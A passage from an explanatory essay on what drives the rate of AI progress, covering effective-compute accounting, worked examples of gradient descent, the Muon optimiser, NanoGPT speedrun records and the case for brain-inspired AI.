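# What drives the rate of AI progress: algorithms, the choice of goals, or the study of the brain

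## What "the rate of AI progress" means and what is said to drive it

The rate of AI progress is how fast AI systems become more capable, or how fast a given capability becomes cheaper to build. Researchers measure it in several ways, some of which produce very different rates for the same years. People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about what drives the progress.

In November 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published error scores for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Each score measured how badly a model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the scores had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.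 The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, took the scores as further reason to think that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepted the scores but offered a more ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with spare computing power already available. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that it is the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, much of the jump came from clearing a backlog, and the recent trend should not be projected into 2027.

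People disagree about which of four causes drives AI progress. Some credit algorithms, the procedures for building and training AI systems, which draw on mathematics, computer science and engineering. Others credit the study of the brain, which they see as the source of the designs that work. A third group thinks the pace depends on goal choice, meaning what researchers decide to aim at. The alternative to all three is computing power, since developers use far more of it every year and the same methods work better with more. Data, meaning the text, images and other examples that systems learn from, is a fifth input, which some writers count as part of algorithms and others count separately.

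The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, says developers are investing heavily in computing power, data generation and research. Work on algorithms, brain science and the choice of goals would all count as research, so much of the dispute is about what that research consists of.

### The basic terms

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units called neurons because biological neurons loosely inspired them. Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, a program computes the size of the error, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over billions or trillions of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations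 in that process. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Developers train models in stages. The first and usually broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for particular tasks, sometimes with further examples and sometimes with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, no human needs to judge it.

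Loss, also called log-perplexity, is a language model's average penalty for wrong predictions over a long text, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that did come. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone guessing the result of a fair coin toss.

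A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, such as a batch of mathematics problems. Benchmarks test the finished system, whereas pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage of training, and people at the leading companies give that loss different weight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

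Progress can look nearly stalled when measured by loss but fast by another of these measures. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

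### Effective compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and training compute. In a simple version that keeps only compute,

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-a}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $k$ and $a$ are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. If both axes are logarithmic, that part of the loss plots as a straight line sloping down.

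This makes it possible to put a price on a better method. Suppose someone trains a model with a new method and gets a lower loss than the old one gives at the same compute. To value the improvement, find that lower loss on the old method's line and read off how much compute the old method would have needed to get there. The ratio between the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain. In the definition of Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an old method that needs three times the compute to match a new one gives the new one a gain of 3. If $g$ stands for the gain, the new method's curve is

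$$L_{\text{new}}(C) = E + k(gC)^{-a}$$

and the model performs as if it had $g$ times the compute it really had. An essay from the research group Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the product $gC$ its usual name, effective compute.

Take some invented round numbers. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and developers also use 4 times as much compute each year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 4 = 12-fold a year. After three years the methods have contributed a factor of 27 and the extra compute a factor of 64, and their product is 1,728. (The real yearly factor for methods is very uncertain: the error bars on published estimates run from around 1.1 to 300.)

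The methods account for about 44% of the growth, and compute accounts for the other 56%. The two factors multiply, but taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, log 12 = log 3 + log 4, so the methods' share is log 3 / log 12. The split is the same whether the growth is measured over one year or three.

That 44% is an accounting figure, and it is easy to read too much into it. Analysts often estimate the contribution of methods by subtracting the effect of compute from total progress and calling the remainder "algorithmic progress". *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measured how much faster people finished office tasks with successive models, compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the economists' term for growth in output that added labour and capital do not explain. In that study, the remainder included the users' own learning as well as better model designs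 and more efficient software. The share also doesn't show what would have happened if research had stopped. A commenter under the forum post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warned that such comparisons help with forecasting but "are not causal models of research".

Multiplying the 3 for algorithms by the 4 for compute assumes that the two are independent, so that a method worth a factor of 3 on a small training run is worth exactly 3 on a huge one. The old and new lines on the logarithmic chart must then be parallel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this condition "scale-free" progress in algorithms, meaning that such progress affects capability only through its product with training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes this assumption and argues that most of the measured gain came from a few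 methods whose advantage grows with compute.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses hypothetical numbers to show that the gain from new methods can depend on the amount of compute. A company trains its best 2025 model with $10^{25}$ FLOP and its best 2026 model, using newer methods, with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the newer methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of a little over 3. If the company used the 2026 methods with only $10^{25}$ FLOP, matching the resulting model with 2025 methods would take $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the factor would be 2.5.

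On the same logarithmic scale as before, the new methods account for 52% of the year's tenfold growth by the company's own calculation and 40% by the second one. The 12-point difference belongs to neither cause alone, because it appears only when the new methods are used with the larger budget. Whether to credit it to algorithms or to computing power depends partly on the purpose of the question. The lower figure is the right one for Davidson, who wants to know how fast AI would improve if computing power stopped growing.

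In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) argue that much work on model design mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training runs from breaking down as they grew, rather than saving compute. Such a method might show no gain in a small test. But developers could not have used four times the compute without it, and the accounting would still credit the whole factor of 4 to computing power.

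Part of the difficulty is that progress can be defined in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes needing less compute to reach the same capability from reaching greater capability with the same compute. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* adds that people often equate the compute that 2020's algorithms would need to match those of 2024 with the compute that 2024's algorithms would save in matching those of 2020, though the two may differ. Estimates also depend on the performance level chosen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition, changing that level changed the estimated time for the compute requirement to halve by up to a factor of ten.

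Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms, and notes that people often call all of this "algorithmic progress". A large estimate of "algorithmic progress" may therefore owe a good deal to better filtering of web pages.

### Pace, direction and origin

People who argue about AI progress often don't distinguish between how fast AI improves, which abilities improve, and where the ideas came from. Evidence about one of these can be irrelevant to another.

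The measured rate of AI progress can depend on which abilities are tested. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, a single steady trend best fit the results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have concentrated on that kind of setting. If so, progress sped up on the abilities developers were training for, but it is doubtful that it did on at least one other ability.

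Where AI's methods came from is also a separate question from how fast AI improves. The idea of a network of simple units came loosely from biology, and the procedure that adjusts the weights is applied calculus. These origins can't explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than in 2025, because artificial neurons and calculus were equally available in both years. Only something that changed can explain the difference, whether more compute, a new method, better data, a different target, or the removal of an obstacle. The change may also come long after the idea. According to gw, the research behind OpenAI's jump in 2026 had been accumulating for two years.

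Even when it is clear when progress sped up, people can disagree about the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and that Anthropic's models did much the same in late 2025. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the first speed-up and that AI coding agents that help with research caused the second. nostalgebraist asks why the second could not also have come from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it a year later.

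### What people mean by goal choice

"The choice of goals drives progress" can be three different claims, depending on whose goal it is.

"The choice of goals" may refer to the aim of a research programme. Pachocki contrasts building a separate technique for each capability with training one general predictor on a very large body of data, and a laboratory that picks the second aim will hire different people and run different experiments for years. The phrase may also refer to the benchmark on which a field competes. Researchers who all report scores on the same image-recognition test will work on whatever raises that score, and the test also becomes the measure of how fast they progress. The Epoch AI essay warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use, which would make progress look faster than it is. Finally, the phrase may refer to the quantity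 that training improves, which is prediction loss during pretraining and reward during reinforcement learning.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. The step from GPT-4o to o3 is decent evidence that changing what training rewards can raise capability scores substantially without a change in pretraining loss. It provides little evidence about whether the field would have moved faster by working on different research problems or competing on different tests.

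The last sense also overlaps with algorithms. Rewarding a model for answers that a computer can check is both a new target and a new training procedure, with its own mathematics and engineering. The Epoch AI essay lists the first reasoning models as a clear case of software progress, alongside the switch to the transformer, the network design behind most current models. Someone who thinks the choice of goals drives progress could cite the same models as their best example.

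## The case for mathematics, computer science and engineering

People who credit algorithms for AI progress point out that a neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Mathematicians, statisticians and engineers were working out how to adjust such functions long before anyone used them to predict text. On this view, AI becomes more powerful when researchers adopt and refine those general tools, which doesn't require knowing how the brain works. Biology supplied the first sketch of an artificial neuron, but Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on the standards that AI borrows from other disciplines, argues that computational considerations rather than biological ones motivated what researchers added later.

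Every operation in training an AI system belongs to mathematics, computer science or engineering, so it is fairly easy to show that AI is built from these fields. It is harder to establish whether they also determine the rate of progress.

### One training step

Suppose a model is given the words "She poured the" and scores three candidates for the next word: 2 for "milk", 1 for "tea" and 0 for "sand". To keep the arithmetic small, the scores here are the parameters, so training adjusts them directly. In a real model, billions of weights produce the scores.

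The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for "milk", 0.245 for "tea" and 0.090 for "sand". Softmax comes from probability and statistics, where researchers use it to model a choice among several categories. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so without softmax there would be no probabilities to compare with the text.

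The text continues with "tea", so the loss on that word is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. Statistics and information theory both lead to this penalty. In statistics, the principle of maximum likelihood is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of these penalties over the whole text. In information theory, the average penalty is the cross-entropy, which measures the length of the text when it is compressed using the model's probabilities. A loss of 1.41 means that "tea" would take up about 2.03 bits.

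A different penalty could ruin the training. Suppose "milk" comes next 60% of the time and "tea" 40%. The logarithmic penalty is lowest, on average, when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A simpler penalty, one minus the probability of the right word, would be lowest on average when the model gave "milk" a probability of 1 and "tea" a probability of 0, so the model would no longer predict "tea" at all.

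Calculus gives the direction in which to move each score. The loss for "tea" is

$$L = \ln \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_{\text{tea}}$$

and its derivative with respect to any score is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right one. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, here 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Gradient descent, the basic method of the field of optimisation, subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters. With a step size of 0.5, the numbers change as follows.

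| | milk | tea | sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Score after | 1.667 | 1.378 | −0.045 |
| Probability after | 0.518 | 0.388 | 0.094 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to about 0.95. "Milk" is still the model's first choice, so a count of right and wrong answers would show no change at all. Training by gradients works because the loss is smooth and drops a little whenever the model becomes a little less wrong. (The probability of "sand" went up slightly although its score went down, because "milk" lost more.)

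A step size of 5 would have done even better on this word, raising the probability of "tea" to 0.99. But if the next text had "milk" in the same place, the loss there would be 6.1. Each example is only a sample of the language, and taking large steps after every sample would keep the weights from settling. Stochastic gradient descent therefore takes small steps based on random batches of examples. It goes back to a 1951 method by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro for solving equations from noisy measurements. Adam, published in 2014, also uses a running record of each weight's recent gradients to give every weight its own step size, because a single step size small enough for the most sensitive weights would barely move the rest. A variant called AdamW became the standard for language models.

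In a real model, the scores come from dozens of layers, each of which mostly multiplies lists of numbers by a matrix of weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 17 million weights. Linear algebra lets developers treat multiplication by the whole matrix as one operation and apply it to thousands of pieces of text at once. If a program handled the connections one at a time, as a diagram of neurons might suggest, most of the chip would sit idle.

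Backpropagation carries the gradient back through those layers. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, so that each layer can reuse what the program has already calculated for the layer after it. Computer scientists call the general technique automatic differentiation. Without it, a developer could change each weight slightly and rerun the model to measure the effect, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion runs for every training step. Backpropagation finds all billion derivatives in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forwards.

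Better mathematics does not always help, though. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the school method takes about $n^3$ operations, and mathematicians have long looked for methods with a smaller exponent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks the smallest proven exponent, which fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, and then only to 2.371339 by 2024. The later records don't help AI developers, because the algorithms behind them are faster only for matrices far too large to store. Fitting ordinary multiplication to the chip does help. As METR notes, Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, had found a better way to divide up one large multiplication. This made that routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

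### Making the step affordable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and numerical analysis is largely the study of the resulting errors. Developers save time and memory by using 16 bits for most numbers instead of 32. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight at exactly 1, and the update is lost. Developers usually prevent this by doing the multiplications in 16 bits but keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

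Computing softmax directly can cause overflow. Scores of 1002, 1001 and 1000 should give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, but $e^{1000}$ is larger than any number the standard formats can hold. Programs therefore subtract the largest score from all of them first, which prevents the overflow without changing the probabilities.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on that trick. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each piece of a text with the others. For a text of 8,192 pieces, the comparisons fill a table of up to 67 million scores, and each row needs a softmax. Older programs wrote the whole table to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. It keeps a running maximum and total for each row, and corrects its earlier results whenever it finds a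 larger score. The final result is the same apart from rounding. FlashAttention does somewhat more arithmetic than the older programs, but it is faster because they spent most of their time moving data, and it moves far less.

Large models also need computer architecture and distributed systems, the study of how to make many machines work as one. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have trained on, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s, and training must also store gradients. Without methods from distributed systems, a model could be no larger than what fits on a single chip. These methods split the model and the examples among the chips, combine the results, and restart the run when a machine fails.

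### Learning without a right answer

In the worked step, the text itself revealed the right word. For many tasks there is no such text, only a test of the finished answer. Calculus can't work on a pass or a fail directly, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the result as it was. Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, get around this. The model chooses at random according to its own probabilities, and the training program then adjusts the probability of whatever it chose:

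$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \ln p(\text{choice})\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the reward for this attempt and $b$ is a typical reward for comparison. If the model picks "tea", the program moves the three scores in the same direction as in the table when the finished answer's reward is above $b$, and in the opposite direction when it is below $b$.

Control theory and operations research deal with rewards that arrive many steps later. In the 1950s Richard Bellman found that the value of a situation depends only on the next reward and the value of the situation that follows:

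$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

The Bellman equation, $V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$, gives the value of a situation $s$ when the best action brings a reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a reward of 10 is one move away, the present situation is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. Without stored values, a program would have to play out every sequence, and ten options at each of ten moves produce ten billion sequences. Systems for games and robots rely heavily on this equation, but training for language models often uses policy gradients without it.

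Search lets a program look ahead, and logic lets it check results. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest and judge moves and a tree search to explore the promising ones further. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof, so a training program can reward sound proofs without a person reading them. Without any check, training could reward persuasive but incorrect proofs as readily as correct ones.

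### Muon

One recent import, Muon, is unusually well documented. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The optimisers Adam and AdamW treat each weight separately. In *Muon optimizer* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues released code that treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit.

Muon first adds up recent gradients, letting older ones fade, so that one odd batch does not throw training off course. For a matrix of weights the result is another matrix, $M$. Linear algebra factors any matrix as

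$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold a set of directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each one, its singular value. Muon discards the strengths and changes the weights by a multiple of $UV^{\top}$, in which every direction counts equally. As Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the intuition is that this keeps the weights from learning along only a few dominant directions.

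Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a method that numerical analysts have studied for decades. The program scales $M$ so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result $X$, and repeats this replacement five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2 X$$

with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Inside the products, the direction matrices cancel each other out. Each pass therefore leaves the directions alone and changes every strength $\sigma$ to $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. Take directions with strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After five passes they stand at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70. A hundredfold spread has disappeared, and the program did nothing but multiply and add matrices, which is what AI chips do best.

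The exact answer would have been 1 for all three, but the inaccuracy doesn't matter much. When Liu and colleagues ran ten passes instead of five, they got a more accurate result but no better model.

The matrix method alone was not enough for large models. Liu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as runs grew, and that the weights and layer outputs kept growing beyond the range that 16-bit numbers represent precisely. They added weight decay, an older method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To correct for the shape of the matrix, they also multiplied each $A \times B$ update by $\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, because large matrices were getting updates that were too small. When all the strengths equal 1, the squared entries of an update add up to the smaller of $A$ and $B$, so a typical entry has size $\sqrt{1/\max(A,B)}$ before the correction.

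Muon was also harder than AdamW to run across many chips. AdamW updates each weight independently, so developers can split a matrix into pieces and have each chip update its own piece. Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration needs the whole matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model trained with Muon, describes its developers' solution. The system gathers the pieces on one chip, runs the iteration, then splits the result and sends the pieces back. It transfers the pieces of other matrices while the iteration runs. This approach roughly halved the time for an optimiser step.

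*Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that the Newton–Schulz iteration can take 2% to 17% of total training time, and presents a faster version. Many weight matrices are much longer in one dimension than in the other, so the new version runs most of the calculation on the small square matrix $XX^{\top}$. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, this cuts the number of operations in a typical program by 68%. The two versions are identical in exact arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the first attempt produced infinities during training, because rounding errors had made some quantities negative that should never be. Rebuilding the small matrix partway through solved the problem. The finished version takes 40–50% less time than the old one and trains models of practically the same quality.

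Researchers disagree about how much training compute Muon saves. Liu and colleagues matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of its compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care and found no gain above 1.4. The gain from the best optimisers, including Muon, shrank to about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues argue that many of the twofold gains in the literature came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the step size in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

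Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the shrinking gain came from poor settings for the larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they worked out mathematically how the settings should change with model size. Muon kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with those rules, but the gain soon vanished with the wrong ones. They also explain that such estimates vary so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. A 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute, so a small lapse in tuning can create or hide most of the gain.

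Later results are similar. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts plain Muon about 10% ahead at 1.2 billion parameters, but a variant that controls the size of the weight matrices stays 20–30% ahead, and its lead grows in longer runs. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon across most lengths of training. The more careful comparisons seem to support a gain of 1.1 to 1.7 times, though companies train much larger models than most of those tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use Muon, and PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, now includes it.

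### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On the main track, entrants have eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants publish their code, so anyone can see which changes produced which gains.

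METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, as the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same chips. With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, METR graded each change by how deep the idea was and where it came from. A shallow change might be an upgrade to a newer library. A moderate change took some expertise to adapt, a deep one was novel or a non-obvious transfer from another area, and a breakthrough was new research that others adopted widely, such as Muon. Contributors either imported an idea directly from a paper or library, adapted it with significant changes, or invented it for the contest.

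Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. On the logarithmic scale used for effective compute, importing produced a little over half of the total speedup, adapting about a third, and inventing about a seventh. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a 21-fold speedup, or nearly nine-tenths of the total on the same scale. Record 12, for example, ran about 30% faster mainly because the contributor made a simple switch to FlexAttention, a sophisticated and newly released tool for programming attention efficiently.

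These numbers fit the claim that AI advances by importing ideas, and none of the study's examples is a finding about the brain. But most of the imports METR names came from other AI research or from software libraries, not directly from mathematics or statistics. Researchers had often brought the ideas from older fields into AI years earlier. The study also counts Muon as an invention, although the iteration at its centre is decades old. If the study had traced every idea to its origin, the invented share would be even smaller.

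Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions. Because of this catching up, the 31-fold figure is a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. The records also leave out failed ideas, and a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. The grading also involves judgement. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post on LessWrong, sorted the speedrun records by type and found that changes to the model's design contributed most, but called the process "inherently subjective".

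METR found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a person. The agents had sped up communication between chips, merged several operations into one, improved how a program read memory, and adjusted the training schedule. One agent, Station, also noticed that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the sample is small and recent human records looked much the same. By August 2026 the count had risen to five, still a fairly small share of the contest's progress.

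Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a larger trial from May 2026, on a track where contestants may change only the optimiser and its settings and must reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The company let Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, experiment for two weeks, and they made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at combining published methods. In a separate phase, they had to show that each idea was new before trying it, and none of those ideas improved on the starting point.

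### Old tools and new combinations

Most of the tools in this case are decades old. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, Robbins and Monro published their method in 1951, and Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward form of automatic differentiation in 1970. The existence of these tools alone therefore can't explain a change of pace like the one in the speedrun, where METR found little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September.

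Defenders can reply that new combinations and faster implementations are the progress. Mathematicians published versions of the Newton–Schulz iteration around 1970, but it did nothing for language models until 2024. It needed large matrices of weights, chips that multiply them quickly at low precision, and people willing to accept 0.7 where the exact answer is 1. FlashAttention is likewise a new arrangement of known techniques. The speedrun is good evidence for this reply because contestants had the same chips and target throughout, so the 31-fold speedup must have come from changes in method.

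However, finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use computing power in addition to what the final program needs. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours of chip time to beat the human record by 2%. A company with more chips will therefore tend to find better algorithms too, so some of what looks like a contribution from mathematics and engineering depends on the growth in computing power.

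It is also unclear how much the mathematics explains. Meaningness complains that competition on benchmarks encourages "atheoretical tinkering" and that few AI methods are well understood. Some of the speedrun's progress came from such tinkering. One record came from simply lowering a cap on the model's scores from 30 to 15. Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun and led the work on Muon, trusts contests more than papers about optimisers. "I only trust speedruns," he wrote, in a remark quoted by the blogger varunneal.

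Tinkering is a form of engineering, so it fits the position. Theory has sometimes led the way as well. Qiu and colleagues derived their scaling rules before testing them, and applying the rules restored a gain that had been disappearing. But this reply can be stretched too far. If every successful change to a training program counts as a success for mathematics and engineering, the view is true almost by definition and no longer explains the pace of progress. It also needs to explain why people find the useful combinations when they do. In Muon's case, experiments that took little compute surely helped, and so did a contest with one fixed target, which made a better optimiser worth looking for and quick to recognise.

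## The case for learning from the brain

People who credit the study of the brain begin with the fact that general intelligence already exists in nature. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, and that very few of them are likely to work. The human brain does work, so studying it should narrow the search. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms, and it can also show which existing ones deserve more effort. If an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to persist with it. (The lead author, Demis Hassabis, trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.)

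Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call for a research programme to find the principles of biological intelligence and build them into machines. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known neural network researchers. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought appeared very late. Zador and colleagues therefore expect reproducing animal skills to be most of the work, and the step from there to human intelligence to be much smaller.

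The brain is also efficient. It runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Some researchers add that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same structure in the regions that handle vision, movement and language. If it uses one learning algorithm throughout, discovering that algorithm could improve AI in many areas at once.

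In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that finer brain scans and faster computers would let researchers reverse-engineer the brain during the 2020s, and that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo backed reverse engineering in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, a 2018 essay from the MIT School of Science. He described a race between reverse engineering, which works back from measurements of the brain, and "forward engineering" that ignores it.

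### Inspiration, copying and emulation

"Learning from the brain" can mean anything from borrowing a rough idea to running a copy of a whole brain in software.

Loose inspiration takes only a rough idea from the brain, such as a network of simple units that work in parallel. An engineer can get the idea from a textbook and change everything else. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, counts AI methods with vaguely brain-inspired origins and no commitment to new biological detail as "weak neuroAI". Such influences are easy to find but, like AI's decades-old mathematical tools, they don't explain much about the pace of AI progress.

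Copying a known mechanism requires neuroscientists to work out what a circuit computes and engineers to know which of its details matter. Hassabis and colleagues mostly have this kind of copying in mind. They want to learn the brain's goals and algorithms and consider how its cells physically work less relevant. Zador and colleagues expect the hardest part to be deciding which details of the circuitry, biophysics and chemistry AI can leave out.

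Emulating a whole brain would take a nearly complete map of its neurons and connections, measurements of how they behave, and a program that reproduces both that behavior and how they change with experience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

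In principle, people could emulate a brain without understanding it, just as they can run ChatGPT without deeply understanding how it works. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that knowing every connection and weight in ChatGPT hasn't brought that deep understanding.

### Which way the ideas travelled

Supporters usually cite a handful of ideas that AI borrowed from the study of the brain. For each one, it helps to ask whether the finding about brains came before the engineering idea, and whether engineers used what the finding actually showed.

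In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a device that fires when enough of its inputs are on. With two inputs, it computes "and" if both must be on, or "or" if one is enough. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added adjustable weights, following the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses.

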